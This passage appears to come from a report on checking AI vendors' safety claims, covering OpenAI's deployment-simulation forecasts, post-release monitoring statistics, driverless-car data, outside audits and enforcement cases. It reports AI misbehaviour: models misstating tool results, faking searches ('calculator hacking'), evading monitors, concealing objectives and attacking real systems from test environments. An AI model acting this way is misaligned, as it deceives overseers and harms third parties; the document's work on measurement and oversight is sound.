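
Across all the releases, OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5 times, so a typical forecast for a field rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Some errors were far larger. These are selected results for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Rate after release | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating results from tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 times too low |
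| Overstating certainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4 times too high |
| Stating facts it had reason to think false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 times too low |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3 times too low |
| Praising or assisting extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 times too low |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 times too low |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. This fault is fairly harmless, but an error of that size would be serious if the fault were dangerous.

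The direction of the errors is more worrying than their median size. Of the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4, 12 were too low, seven were too high and one was correct to the precision given. All nine errors larger than a factor of 1.5 were underestimates, which make a safety margin look bigger than it is. A deployer could compensate by multiplying each forecast by a fixed factor. A factor of 4 would have covered every category except calculator hacking, but a factor chosen from one release may not suit the next.

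Overall, the simulation's forecasts were about as accurate as simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as GPT-5.2, because many of the rates hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in eight of the 11 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Over three releases, it predicted the direction of 12 of 13 such changes in disallowed content, compared with seven for the challenging prompts.

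Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. They improved the simulation after the release and registered new forecasts on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They therefore could not adjust the forecasts to fit the outcomes, but the published forecast errors come from a method that OpenAI finished after the model was in use. The team also reports that it found mistakes in its comparison figures after seeing the outcomes, and that correcting them weakened the case for the simulation.

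To find out where the errors came from, researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its recent conversations and compared the result with its real behaviour. Most of the large errors remained, so the main cause was a difference between the simulation and the live system, not a change in what users asked. Without that difference, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. OpenAI says it has since fixed one likely cause, a separate software pipeline for generating the test replies.

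Both rates also depend on the same AI grader. If the grader misses half of the cases in both, the forecast will still match the rate measured after release, but the real rate will be twice as high as either. Agreement between the two rates therefore doesn't show whether the grader is accurate, and people have to check that separately.

### Rare failures, agents and outside testers

Deployment simulation can't replace tests for rare catastrophes. OpenAI doesn't expect it to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of a million. New features can also lead to kinds of conversation that old records don't contain.

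Agents are harder to simulate than chatbots because their actions depend on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead used a second model to simulate the response to each action, and tried this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI's employees. Another model was then shown pairs of real and simulated sessions and had to pick the real one. At first, it mistook the simulated session for the real one only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulator the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past responses.

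OpenAI has since compared two models using a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Its summary doesn't give the rates themselves, so a deployer can't calculate a safety margin from the comparison.

Outsiders have no access to OpenAI's conversations, but they can use public ones. The team repeated its forecasts with 100,000 WildChat conversations, which people had with much older models in 2023 and 2024. The average error grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. In 63.9 per cent of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave less, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. These results are good enough for a rough warning but are weak support for choosing a model.

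The pharmacy chain can compare test results with field results more easily than most outsiders because it has its own records. Before moving from the March snapshot to the June one, it could repeat its validation on past questions, with names and prescription numbers removed, and later compare the result with the field rate.

### The withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, a silent update that had passed OpenAI's tests made GPT-4o too agreeable, a fault known as sycophancy. A version number wouldn't have helped anyone predict this. A chatbot can refuse harmful requests and score well in exams but still praise a customer's plan to stop taking a prescribed drug.

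Usage-based tests might have caught the flattery, but probably not through the list of known faults. None of the 20 categories in the 2026 study covers ordinary flattery, though the nearest are encouraging emotional dependence and reinforcing delusions. Detection would have depended on the search for unlisted misbehaviour, and there is little evidence that this search works. Williams and colleagues show that it would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out, but that is a single success with a fairly common fault. Their claim that GPT-5.4 introduced nothing new above about 3 cases per 100,000 assumes that the search finds every fault with at least ten examples in the sample.

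Flattery is also hard to notice in a single answer. Testers who thought to look for it could run a more sensitive check. They would show people the old and new models' replies to the same message side by side, without saying which is which, and ask them to pick the more flattering one. If people picked the new model's reply in 120 of 200 pairs, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about 53 to 67 per cent, so chance would be an unlikely explanation.

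### What to monitor after release

Testing can't anticipate every fault, so deployers also need to watch the system in use. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as NIST AI 800-4, divides this monitoring into six kinds. The report draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. The pharmacy chain examples below are illustrations.

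| Kind of monitoring | What the pharmacy chain might check | A difficulty the NIST report names |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether doses are still correct | Detecting gradual drift |
| Operational | Whether the service is available and fast | Logging across many separate systems |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand the answers | Capturing how people and the system influence each other |
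| Security | Whether people are misusing the chatbot | Identifying deceptive behaviour |
| Compliance | Whether it follows pharmacy and privacy law | Keeping track of complicated rules |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers' health improves | Defining measures of benefit |

Human factors made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the literature, and Rao and colleagues think this could mean that researchers have neglected the subject. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots supports that reading, since most of the failures there arose in the interaction between the user and the model.

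Some gaps affect all six kinds. Participants couldn't find trusted standards for monitoring. One said that "it's often unclear what exactly to monitor and how", and another said that nobody had a plan for responding to anomalies. Logs may contain private information, and companies share little about incidents. The report doesn't measure how common these complaints are or recommend a particular method.

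### A monitoring plan with numbers

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) proposes treating the task as a statistical problem. The deployer states a limit, such as a tolerable failure rate, and keeps estimating the chance that the system has exceeded it.

After release, the chain should count errors using the same definition as in its tests, a dose that two pharmacists both mark as wrong. Vadlamani and colleagues illustrate the danger of leaving the definition open with COMPAS, a tool that US courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that it wrongly labelled Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants, while its developer replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for each group. The two sides applied different definitions of fairness to the same data.

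Thirty wrong doses in a month mean little unless the chain knows whether the chatbot answered 3,000 dose questions or 200,000. The chain therefore has to log every answer, including those nobody complained about.

Pharmacists should read a random sample of answers as well as those that customers or software have flagged. A targeted search finds more failures for the same effort. OpenAI's LASER method, for example, combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to pick out the conversations most worth examining. But a targeted sample is chosen to contain the worst cases, so its share of failures is not the failure rate in the field.

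Reviewing a random sample of answers helps estimate how many errors complaints miss. Suppose the chatbot gives 200,000 answers in a month, and customers' complaints lead to 30 confirmed wrong doses. Pharmacists then read 3,000 random answers from the rest and find 3 more. That suggests complaints missed about 200 cases and caught about 13 per cent of the total (30 / 230). The estimated field rate is 1.15 per 1,000, slightly above the chain's limit of 1 per 1,000. But because the sample contains only three cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the field rate runs from about 0.4 to 3.1 per 1,000, and the chain needs to read more answers to tell whether the rate exceeds the limit.

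Automatic monitors need the same check. OpenAI now runs a monitor on all of Astra's external work with tools, but also reports that Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors when testers told it to. A month without alerts could mean that nothing went wrong or that the monitor missed a problem.

**Set the alarm threshold in advance.** Suppose pharmacists read 1,000 random answers a week, and the chain decides to investigate if they find four or more wrong doses. The chance of an alarm in any week depends on the field rate:

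| Field rate | Expected errors in the sample | Chance of an alarm each week |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 (the published figure) | 0.1 | Less than 0.001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (the tolerable rate) | 1 | 1.9% |
| 1 in 500 | 2 | 14% |
| 1 in 200 | 5 | 73% |

If the error rate in the field doubles from the tolerable rate to 1 in 500, the alarm takes seven weeks on average to go off. At 50,000 answers a week, about 700 customers would receive a wrong dose before then. Lowering the threshold to three errors would raise the chance of detection to 32 per cent a week, but would cause about four false alarms a year at the tolerable rate. The chain can weigh slower detection against more false alarms calmly before release, whereas a manager who sees four errors in a busy week will be tempted to explain them away. The plan should also state what happens after an alarm, such as sending all dose questions to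 a pharmacist until the cause is clear.

One month of monitoring without finding misbehaviour isn't enough reason to stop. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more over the life of one GPT-5 model than between one model and the next, although changes to the system prompt may explain some of that. The failures that monitoring finds are also useful for building the next test. OpenAI reports that it built evaluations from incidents with a long-running agent, and that improving results on those evaluations led to safer behaviour in deployment.

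### Automated vehicles

Driverless cars have some of the best public records of any AI system in use, because regulators require companies to report what goes wrong. These records also show how easily people misinterpret monitoring data. Lin, Guo and colleagues argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) that data collected to satisfy a regulator rarely supports a comparison between systems. They base this argument on earlier work and report no new measurements.

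California's reports record disengagements, when a test car's automated driving stops and a person takes over. The state's vehicle department says it didn't design the reports for comparing companies. Each company chooses its own routes, and that choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose company A's cars disengage once every 10,000 miles in quiet suburbs and once every 1,000 miles downtown, while company B's cars disengage half as often in both places. B would still report more disengagements per mile if it drove only downtown and A drove only in the suburbs.

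| Over 100,000 miles | Miles in suburbs | Miles downtown | Disengagements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 90,000 | 10,000 | 19 |
| Company B | 10,000 | 90,000 | 45.5 |

Company B's cars perform better on every road, yet they have more than twice as many disengagements. A company could also improve its disengagement figure by telling its drivers to intervene less, which would make the testing more dangerous.

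The federal government collects reports of crashes instead, under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. Crashes are closer to the harm people care about. But the government doesn't collect the miles driven under this order, several reports may describe the same crash, and some companies learn of more crashes than others because their cars send back more data. A company with better sensors and more customers may therefore appear more dangerous. The reports are still useful for their original purpose of alerting the regulator to crashes that need investigating.

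Studies that compare crashes per mile with the rate for human drivers provide stronger evidence. Lin and colleagues discuss one that Waymo published, covering 7.14 million miles without a human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers. Even if no one had died in Waymo's 7.14 million miles, the death rate could therefore still be nearly 40 times the human one.

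For more common crashes, the result depends heavily on the human baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that driverless cars have 10 injury crashes in 7.14 million miles, or 1.4 per million miles. Police records show 2 per million miles for human drivers, but researchers estimate that a third of injury crashes go unreported, which would make the real rate 3.

| Human baseline | Expected crashes in 7.14 million miles | Apparent reduction | Could chance explain it? |
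|---|---|---|---|
| 2 per million miles (recorded) | 14.3 | 30% | Yes |
| 3 per million miles (corrected) | 21.4 | 53% | Probably not |

The cars' record is the same in both rows, but whether it is evidence of greater safety depends on an estimate of unreported crashes. A critic could say that correcting for these crashes makes the cars look safer than they are. The company could reply that, without the correction, the comparison would be between complete and incomplete records.

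The choice of baseline can also bias the comparison in either direction. If the cars drive only in cities, a baseline that includes motorways will usually make them look worse, because motorways have fewer crashes per mile. If they stay off the road in snowstorms, a baseline that includes snow will make them look better. A fair comparison has to match the roads, places, conditions and types of crash.

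Waymo has the mileage records that public crash databases lack, but it also benefits from a favourable result. Lin and colleagues don't regard company authorship as a reason to dismiss a study like this, but they want the definitions and the method of constructing the baseline to be public, and the results to be independently replicated where possible.

One proposal is that anyone making a comparative claim first write an "evaluation contract", which states the capability, the outcome measured, the opportunities for it to occur, the conditions of use, how the data were produced and what the system is being compared with. A pharmacy chain, for example, would need one to claim that its chatbot is safer than its telephone line. The chatbot keeps a record of every answer, whereas a pharmacist's mistake on the phone is discovered only if a customer complains. Comparing the known errors would therefore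 make the chatbot look worse even if it made fewer. The chain would have to record a random sample of calls, with the callers' consent, and have the same pharmacists grade the phone and chatbot answers to similar questions.

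## Who checks vendors' claims, and how often

Vendors do most of the checking of their own safety claims. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and reports that 68 per cent were internal. Outsiders did the other 166 or so, roughly two per card. The same few outside organisations work with several developers, and some take money from the developers they help to evaluate. The count covers only what companies and funders disclose, so it leaves out tests that no system card mentions.

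A buyer who wants more than the vendor's own claims can look for a promise to allow outside checks and for signs that the vendor acts on the findings. Researchers have counted both the promises and the signs of action.

### Promises of outside verification

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety frameworks of twelve AI companies on 65 criteria. A score of 0 means that the framework doesn't mention a practice, and 100 per cent means that it commits to an exemplary version. The median overall score was 18 per cent. These are the results on outside checks:

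| What the framework promises | Highest score | Company |
|---|---|---|
| External audit or review | 90% | G42 |
| Outsiders repeat the capability tests | 50% | Anthropic |
| Outsiders repeat the stress tests of safeguards | 50% | Anthropic |
| Outsiders verify that security measures are sufficient | 25% | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| Outsiders verify that safeguards against misuse are sufficient | 25% | OpenAI, G42 |
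| The company won't interfere with outsiders' findings | 0% | None |

The row on misuse safeguards is the most relevant to published refusal rates and attack success rates. OpenAI and G42 score highest on it, but both leave outside verification to their own discretion. Even a high score can reflect a narrow commitment. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on external audit for committing to a roughly annual review of whether it had followed its procedures, not whether they worked.

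The scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, and a company may invite more or less scrutiny than its framework promises. xAI, for example, had committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. The scoring also involves judgment, and SaferAI, the organisation behind it, helped G42 write the framework that scored highest on external audit. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score. Anthropic has since replaced the version of its framework that they assessed.

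### What companies do with outside findings

For *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center collected 449 outside evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 as adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that might pose a credible safety hazard. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk.

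They found no specific and proportionate response on the public record for 154 of the 179 (86 per cent). A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and attributed it to the finding. Policymakers took up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, but only one case involved binding action.

A developer that fixed a fault quietly, or without crediting the evaluator, would count as not having responded, so the 86 per cent figure doesn't mean that companies ignored 154 hazards. But a buyer who reads about a weakness in a model benefits little from an unannounced repair, because the buyer doesn't know whether to keep derating the system.

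### Hospitals and medical devices

Hospitals are among the few buyers that researchers have surveyed to find out how many check the models they use. In *Health Affairs*, Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,425 US hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. About 65 per cent used predictive models. Of those, 61 per cent had evaluated models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 per cent had evaluated them for bias. So about a quarter of all the hospitals (0.65 × 0.39) used predictive models but did not report checking their accuracy on local data.

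Hospitals with higher operating margins were more likely to evaluate their models, which suggests that money and staff are part of the explanation. The survey relied on hospitals' own accounts and did not measure the quality of their tests, so a hospital that ran one small check could look much like one that ran a silent trial on 200,000 encounters. The data are three years old, and practice may have improved since then.

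The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device manufacturer's evidence before the device goes on sale, but that evidence need not include a clinical study. *Not all AI health tools with regulatory authorization are clinically validated* (Chouffani El Fassi et al., 2024) examined 521 AI devices that the FDA had authorised up to 2022 and found no published clinical validation data for 226 of them (43 per cent). Manufacturers had tested only 22 (4 per cent) in randomised trials. Some manufacturers may hold unpublished data, and a randomised trial would be excessive for a tool that merely measures an image. The FDA has authorised many more devices since. But a hospital can't tell from authorisation alone whether anyone has tested a device on patients like its own.

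### Four levels of assurance

A claim that a model "passed an independent audit" could mean three weeks of testing through an API or several years of unrestricted access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to distinguish such audits. The levels differ in how much the auditor sees, how long the audit lasts and how much the auditor has to trust the company.

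| Level | Duration | Access | Resistance to deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with safety filters on or off, and some internal information | Takes company statements largely at face value |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals, samples of training logs, internal documents and staff interviews | Can catch negligence and cherry-picked results, but not sophisticated fraud |
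| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models and training data, and authority to examine any process | Can catch most concealment, unless someone has compromised the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Designed to catch deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs |

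If a vendor publishes a refusal rate of 99 per cent, an auditor at AAL-1 could send the model a private set of harmful prompts and check whether it refuses at a similar rate. At AAL-2, the auditor would also repeat some of the vendor's own tests, ask staff how they chose the published result, and use statistical signatures to check that the audited model is the one in service. At AAL-3, the auditor would also keep monitoring for changes afterwards. AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the vendor is trying to cheat, such as when a government verifies compliance with a treaty.

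Most current assessments don't reach the first level, AAL-1. Brundage and colleagues reviewed practice as of December 2025 and found that most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. They describe AAL-1 as the highest level in current practice, and count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first examples. They thought AAL-2 would become achievable in early to mid-2026. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible. If companies and funders invested heavily, the earliest dates they guessed were early 2027 for AAL-3 and late 2027 for AAL-4.

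The paper estimates, with what it calls very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The two highest levels could cost several million dollars a year. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations that sell or conduct evaluations and would benefit from more demand for audits, although being listed as an author doesn't imply agreement with the whole paper.

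The levels are also meant for judging a company, but a buyer usually has a narrower question. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit of a well-behaved flagship model can miss a riskier internal one, which matters to a regulator worried about theft of model weights. A pharmacy chain cares mainly about the system that answers its customers, and even an AAL-3 audit of the vendor wouldn't measure how often that system gives a wrong dose on the chain's website.

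### Claims that nobody has the access to check

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) compares what rules require with what outside evaluators can see. Its inventory lists 17 laws and other governance instruments from at least 13 jurisdictions, plus four comparators, including a vetoed Californian bill and companies' voluntary frameworks.

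For each entry, they estimate the access its evidence presumes (A) and the access evaluators routinely get (V). The scale has five levels, from lowest to highest: observing outputs, reading documents, partial access to internals, full access, and access embedded in the state. If V is lower than A, there is an "audit gap", which they call amber if existing methods of controlled access could close it and red if they could not.

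All seven instruments they discuss in detail had at least one gap. Singapore's testing framework came closest to having none, with a mixed green and amber rating. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, was rated red. The other five were rated amber: the EU's rules for the most capable models, South Korea's AI law, India's guidelines, the Council of Europe's convention and the OECD's 2019 recommendation.

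Their main argument concerns claims of absence, such as that a model has no hidden objectives. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same record as a model without one, so more of the same testing can't tell them apart. Methods that read a model's internal activity might be able to. They cite an experiment in which probes of this kind caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, but the experimenters needed access to internals that outside evaluators rarely have.

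This is a position paper, and the ratings depend on how its two authors read each text. They also based V on voluntary agreements from 2024 and 2025 and excluded one-off arrangements, so deeper access granted since then doesn't appear. They accept that testing behaviour is often adequate for more modest claims, such as limits on bias or a narrow capability. A rate of wrong doses is a claim of this kind, and a buyer can check it without seeing the weights.

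### Who should pay for the check and who should run it

When the vendor pays for an evaluation, the evaluator gets access to unreleased models and help from the people who built them, and customers don't each have to pay to repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, says that outside assessments can confirm safety claims and add independent methods and expertise, "where appropriate". The vendor usually decides when they are appropriate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that evaluators often get limited access and information, and little time.

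Payment creates a conflict of interest even if nobody asks for a favourable result. Brundage and colleagues cite the audit failures at Enron and Wirecard as warnings about auditors that depend on a few large clients. They recommend that auditors disclose financial ties and observe a cooling-off period when staff move between auditing and industry. Evaluators have proposed their own minimum conditions. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), these cover model access, pay that depends on the outcome, and recusal.

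Removing evaluators' financial incentives wouldn't remove every bias. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) note in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps with the staff of the companies they assess. People who share a social circle and a view of which risks matter may overlook the same problems.

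A buyer can test the configuration it will use on its own customers' questions, and it has no reason to flatter the vendor. But it rarely knows how the vendor trained the model, some vendors' terms may restrict benchmarking, and a small firm can't afford much testing. Buyers also may not control the records of their own system. Kalkar and colleagues cite Michigan's unemployment agency, which relied on an outside developer for data about its automated system. When the state's auditor general asked for the data, the agency failed to provide credible and complete records in time, which impeded later audits.

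Governments that run the tests themselves can protect secrets, compel cooperation where the law allows it, and test without warning, as the GAO did. They also have less of a commercial stake in the result. Brundage and colleagues doubt that most governments can hire enough specialists or adapt fast enough, and worry about concentrating oversight in one institution. They favour private auditors under public supervision, as in financial auditing. That arrangement still needs a regulator with enough expertise to recognise a bad audit.

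The buyer's test is the most informative of the three for everyday harms such as a wrong dose, because it measures the failure rate under the buyer's operating conditions. No buyer can test claims about bioweapons or theft of the model's weights, so either the state or auditors paid by the vendor must check them.

### How much access, and how often

Testing through a public interface is cheap, exposes no secrets, and measures what customers receive. It can refute a published failure rate if the tester reproduces the stated conditions. But it can't show which results the vendor left out or what the model could do without its filters.

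Internal access lets evaluators answer those questions, but it also creates risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, lists theft of intellectual property, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon among them. Companies can reduce these risks by lending evaluators monitored computers or having them work on site. Evaluators should also be able to keep their test cases confidential from the vendor.

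A vendor could also misuse confidentiality to withhold unfavorable evidence. Kalkar and colleagues suggest that evaluators record what they need before testing starts and that a neutral authority settle disputes. They would also let an evaluator conclude that the evidence was insufficient. A vendor would then gain little by withholding records, because the published result would be that nobody could verify the claim.

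A one-off test is easier to budget for and to compare with others, but it goes out of date. If a vendor replaces its model every three months, a test of one version describes the current product for at most three months. One-off tests can also come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version before release could not have caught the agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because the incident happened much earlier in development. Apollo has been preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but the timing of the incident supports it.

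Continuous checking can repeat some checks more often than others. Brundage and colleagues would automatically monitor things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour, and review major releases and serious incidents as they happen. They would periodically audit, in depth, things that change more slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions. Each finding would include the assumptions it depends on and lapse when one of them stopped being true.

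### Tracing a faulty test afterwards

Evaluators make mistakes too, and a buyer may learn of one only months after relying on the result. A 2026 commentary in SC Media, a cybersecurity publication, gives examples from that summer. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of its hacking evaluations and found three cases in which models had reached real systems through outside test environments. In a test that the evaluation company Irregular ran for OpenAI, the supposedly sealed environment had internet access. The fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model attacked the real site. Irregular later traced the incidents its customers had disclosed to a single fault in one scenario.

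The commentary proposes three additions to testing contracts:

1. **A record of every run.** The evaluator would log the date, the version of the test software, the network settings, the list of targets, and the configuration of the model and its safeguards.
2. **Notice of faults in shared equipment.** The evaluator would have to tell every customer whose runs used a faulty setup, even if it discovered the fault during someone else's test.
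3. **A right to trace past runs.** The customer could ask which of its earlier tests had used that setup, and the evaluator would have to answer.

These clauses would protect the accuracy of published figures as well as bystanders. Suppose an evaluator tests the pharmacy chain's chatbot in March and discovers in June that some of the machines running it had used an older snapshot. If 1,000 of the chain's 2,995 clean answers came from those machines, only 1,995 still count, and the upper confidence bound rises from 0.1 to 0.15 per cent. Without run records, the chain couldn't tell which answers to discard and would have to repeat the whole test.

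The cost, mostly for storage and bookkeeping, is modest compared with that of an audit. The commentary includes no evidence on how many existing contracts contain such clauses.

### What the law requires

In the EU, the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The Act lets it demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or to source code. It can fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers don't oblige the Commission to test every model. The Code of Practice calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but, as Charnock and colleagues point out, doesn't specify what that means in practice.

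American law is a patchwork of state measures. Kalkar and colleagues list those in place by October 2026:

| Law | What it does | Does it require an outside check? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Requires annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 | Yes, for catastrophic risks |
| California SB 813 | Lets the state designate qualified verification organisations | No |
| California AB 1405 | Requires AI auditors to register with the state by 2029 | No |
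| Connecticut HB 5222 | Sets up a pilot with up to five verification organisations | No, but a verified company may use the result as evidence in civil cases |
| Virginia HB 797 | Commissions a study of whether such organisations would be useful | No |

Illinois is the only state on the list that requires developers to be audited, and no audit is due before 2028. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require assessments of the largest developers every six months, again for catastrophic risks. None of these measures would make a vendor prove the error rate of a customer-service chatbot. Kalkar and colleagues criticise the emphasis on catastrophic risks because businesses also need evidence about more common harms. Buyers can test for common harms themselves, which makes the legislators' choice defensible, but many buyers lack the necessary money or records.

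At the White House on 29 September 2026, the leaders of several large AI companies signed a voluntary accord that includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

### What became of the September pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same.

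Anthropic has so far gone further. Its *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that a team from METR had begun work with such access. Clubic's French report, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, says that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data or privileged legal correspondence, and they generally don't see the models' architecture, because METR also works with competitors.

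METR may publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can only black out passages in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can say publicly if it thinks the cuts are excessive. This improves on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored, none of which promised not to interfere with outside findings. METR's access also resembles AAL-2, but whether it qualifies would depend on how much of the models' internals METR can examine and what it does with the access.

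The arrangement with Accenture, a consulting firm, looks less independent. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. But according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. The partnership gives Accenture a reason to want Anthropic to do well, even though Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client.

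OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, on 16 November. In the blog commentary *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of Altman's pledge because they don't provide employee-level access. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House accord, which Mowshowitz finds plausible because the accord's terms are less demanding than the pledge.

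Evaluators also need employees who feel free to talk to them. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, apparently a repost of a CNBC report, says OpenAI dismissed three employees in the autumn for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and the public evidence doesn't show which account is correct.

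It is too early to judge the results of embedded evaluations. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that they may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims and report the outcome publicly. Readers could then count how many claims held up, which they can't do from a general statement that evaluators were present.

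### Enforcement over accuracy claims

Consumer protection law can penalise a vendor for making a claim without evidence, even if nobody checked the claim in advance. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the attorney general of Texas have each used such laws against companies that advertised the accuracy of AI products.

| Company and product | Claim | Evidence against it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
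| Workado, a detector of AI-written text | 98 per cent accurate | Independent testing found 53 per cent accuracy on general-purpose text | FTC order, final in August 2025, barring accuracy claims without reliable evidence |
| Evolv, security scanners for schools and other venues | Would detect all weapons and ignore harmless items | A scanner missed a seven-inch knife later used in a school stabbing | FTC settlement in November 2024, barring unsupported claims and letting some schools cancel their contracts |
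| Pieces Technologies, software that summarises hospital records | "Severe hallucination rate" below 1 in 100,000 | State investigators concluded that the figure was probably inaccurate | Texas settlement in September 2024, requiring the company to explain such figures |

The FTC alleged that Workado advertised its AI-detection tool for all sorts of writing, although the underlying model had been trained to classify academic text. On a test set split evenly between human and AI writing, 53 per cent accuracy is barely better than chance.

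Evolv promised that its scanner would detect weapons and raise few false alarms, but improving one tends to worsen the other. After the stabbing in October 2022, school officials made the scanner more sensitive, and the false alarm rate reached 50 per cent, according to the FTC's complaint. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate at the same setting.

The Pieces case is the weakest as evidence about the product, because Texas published no competing error rate and the company denied wrongdoing. But the claim would have been very hard to support. By the rule of three, showing a severe error rate below 1 in 100,000 requires checking about 300,000 summaries against the patients' records and finding no severe errors.

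All three companies settled, and none paid a fine. The settlements also came late for anyone who had relied on the claims. The FTC acted against Evolv more than two years after the stabbing. The Texas settlement may be the most useful model for buyers. It requires Pieces either to define any accuracy figure it advertises and explain how it was calculated, or to have an independent auditor substantiate the figure. A hospital can write the same condition into a purchase contract without waiting for a regulator.

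## How unverified figures change actual risk

If a chatbot gives a wrong dose in 1 answer in 1,000, it does so whatever figure its vendor publishes. A wrong figure adds to the harm only when it changes what people do. For example, they may use the system more widely or drop a protection that no longer seems necessary.

### What a tenfold error costs

The expected harm from a system is:

expected harm = uses × failure rate × severity

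Suppose a wrong dose costs £200 to treat on average. The pharmacy chain plans for a million answers a year and believes the published failure rate of 1 in 10,000, so it expects 100 wrong doses and £20,000 in treatment costs. If the true rate is 1 in 1,000, it should expect 1,000 wrong doses and £200,000 in treatment costs, ten times what it planned for.

The share of that harm caused by the figure depends on what the chain would have done if it had known the true rate. Suppose it would have limited the chatbot to 200,000 simple questions, with pharmacists reading every answer and catching nine out of ten wrong doses.

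| | Chain knows the true rate | Chain believes the published rate |
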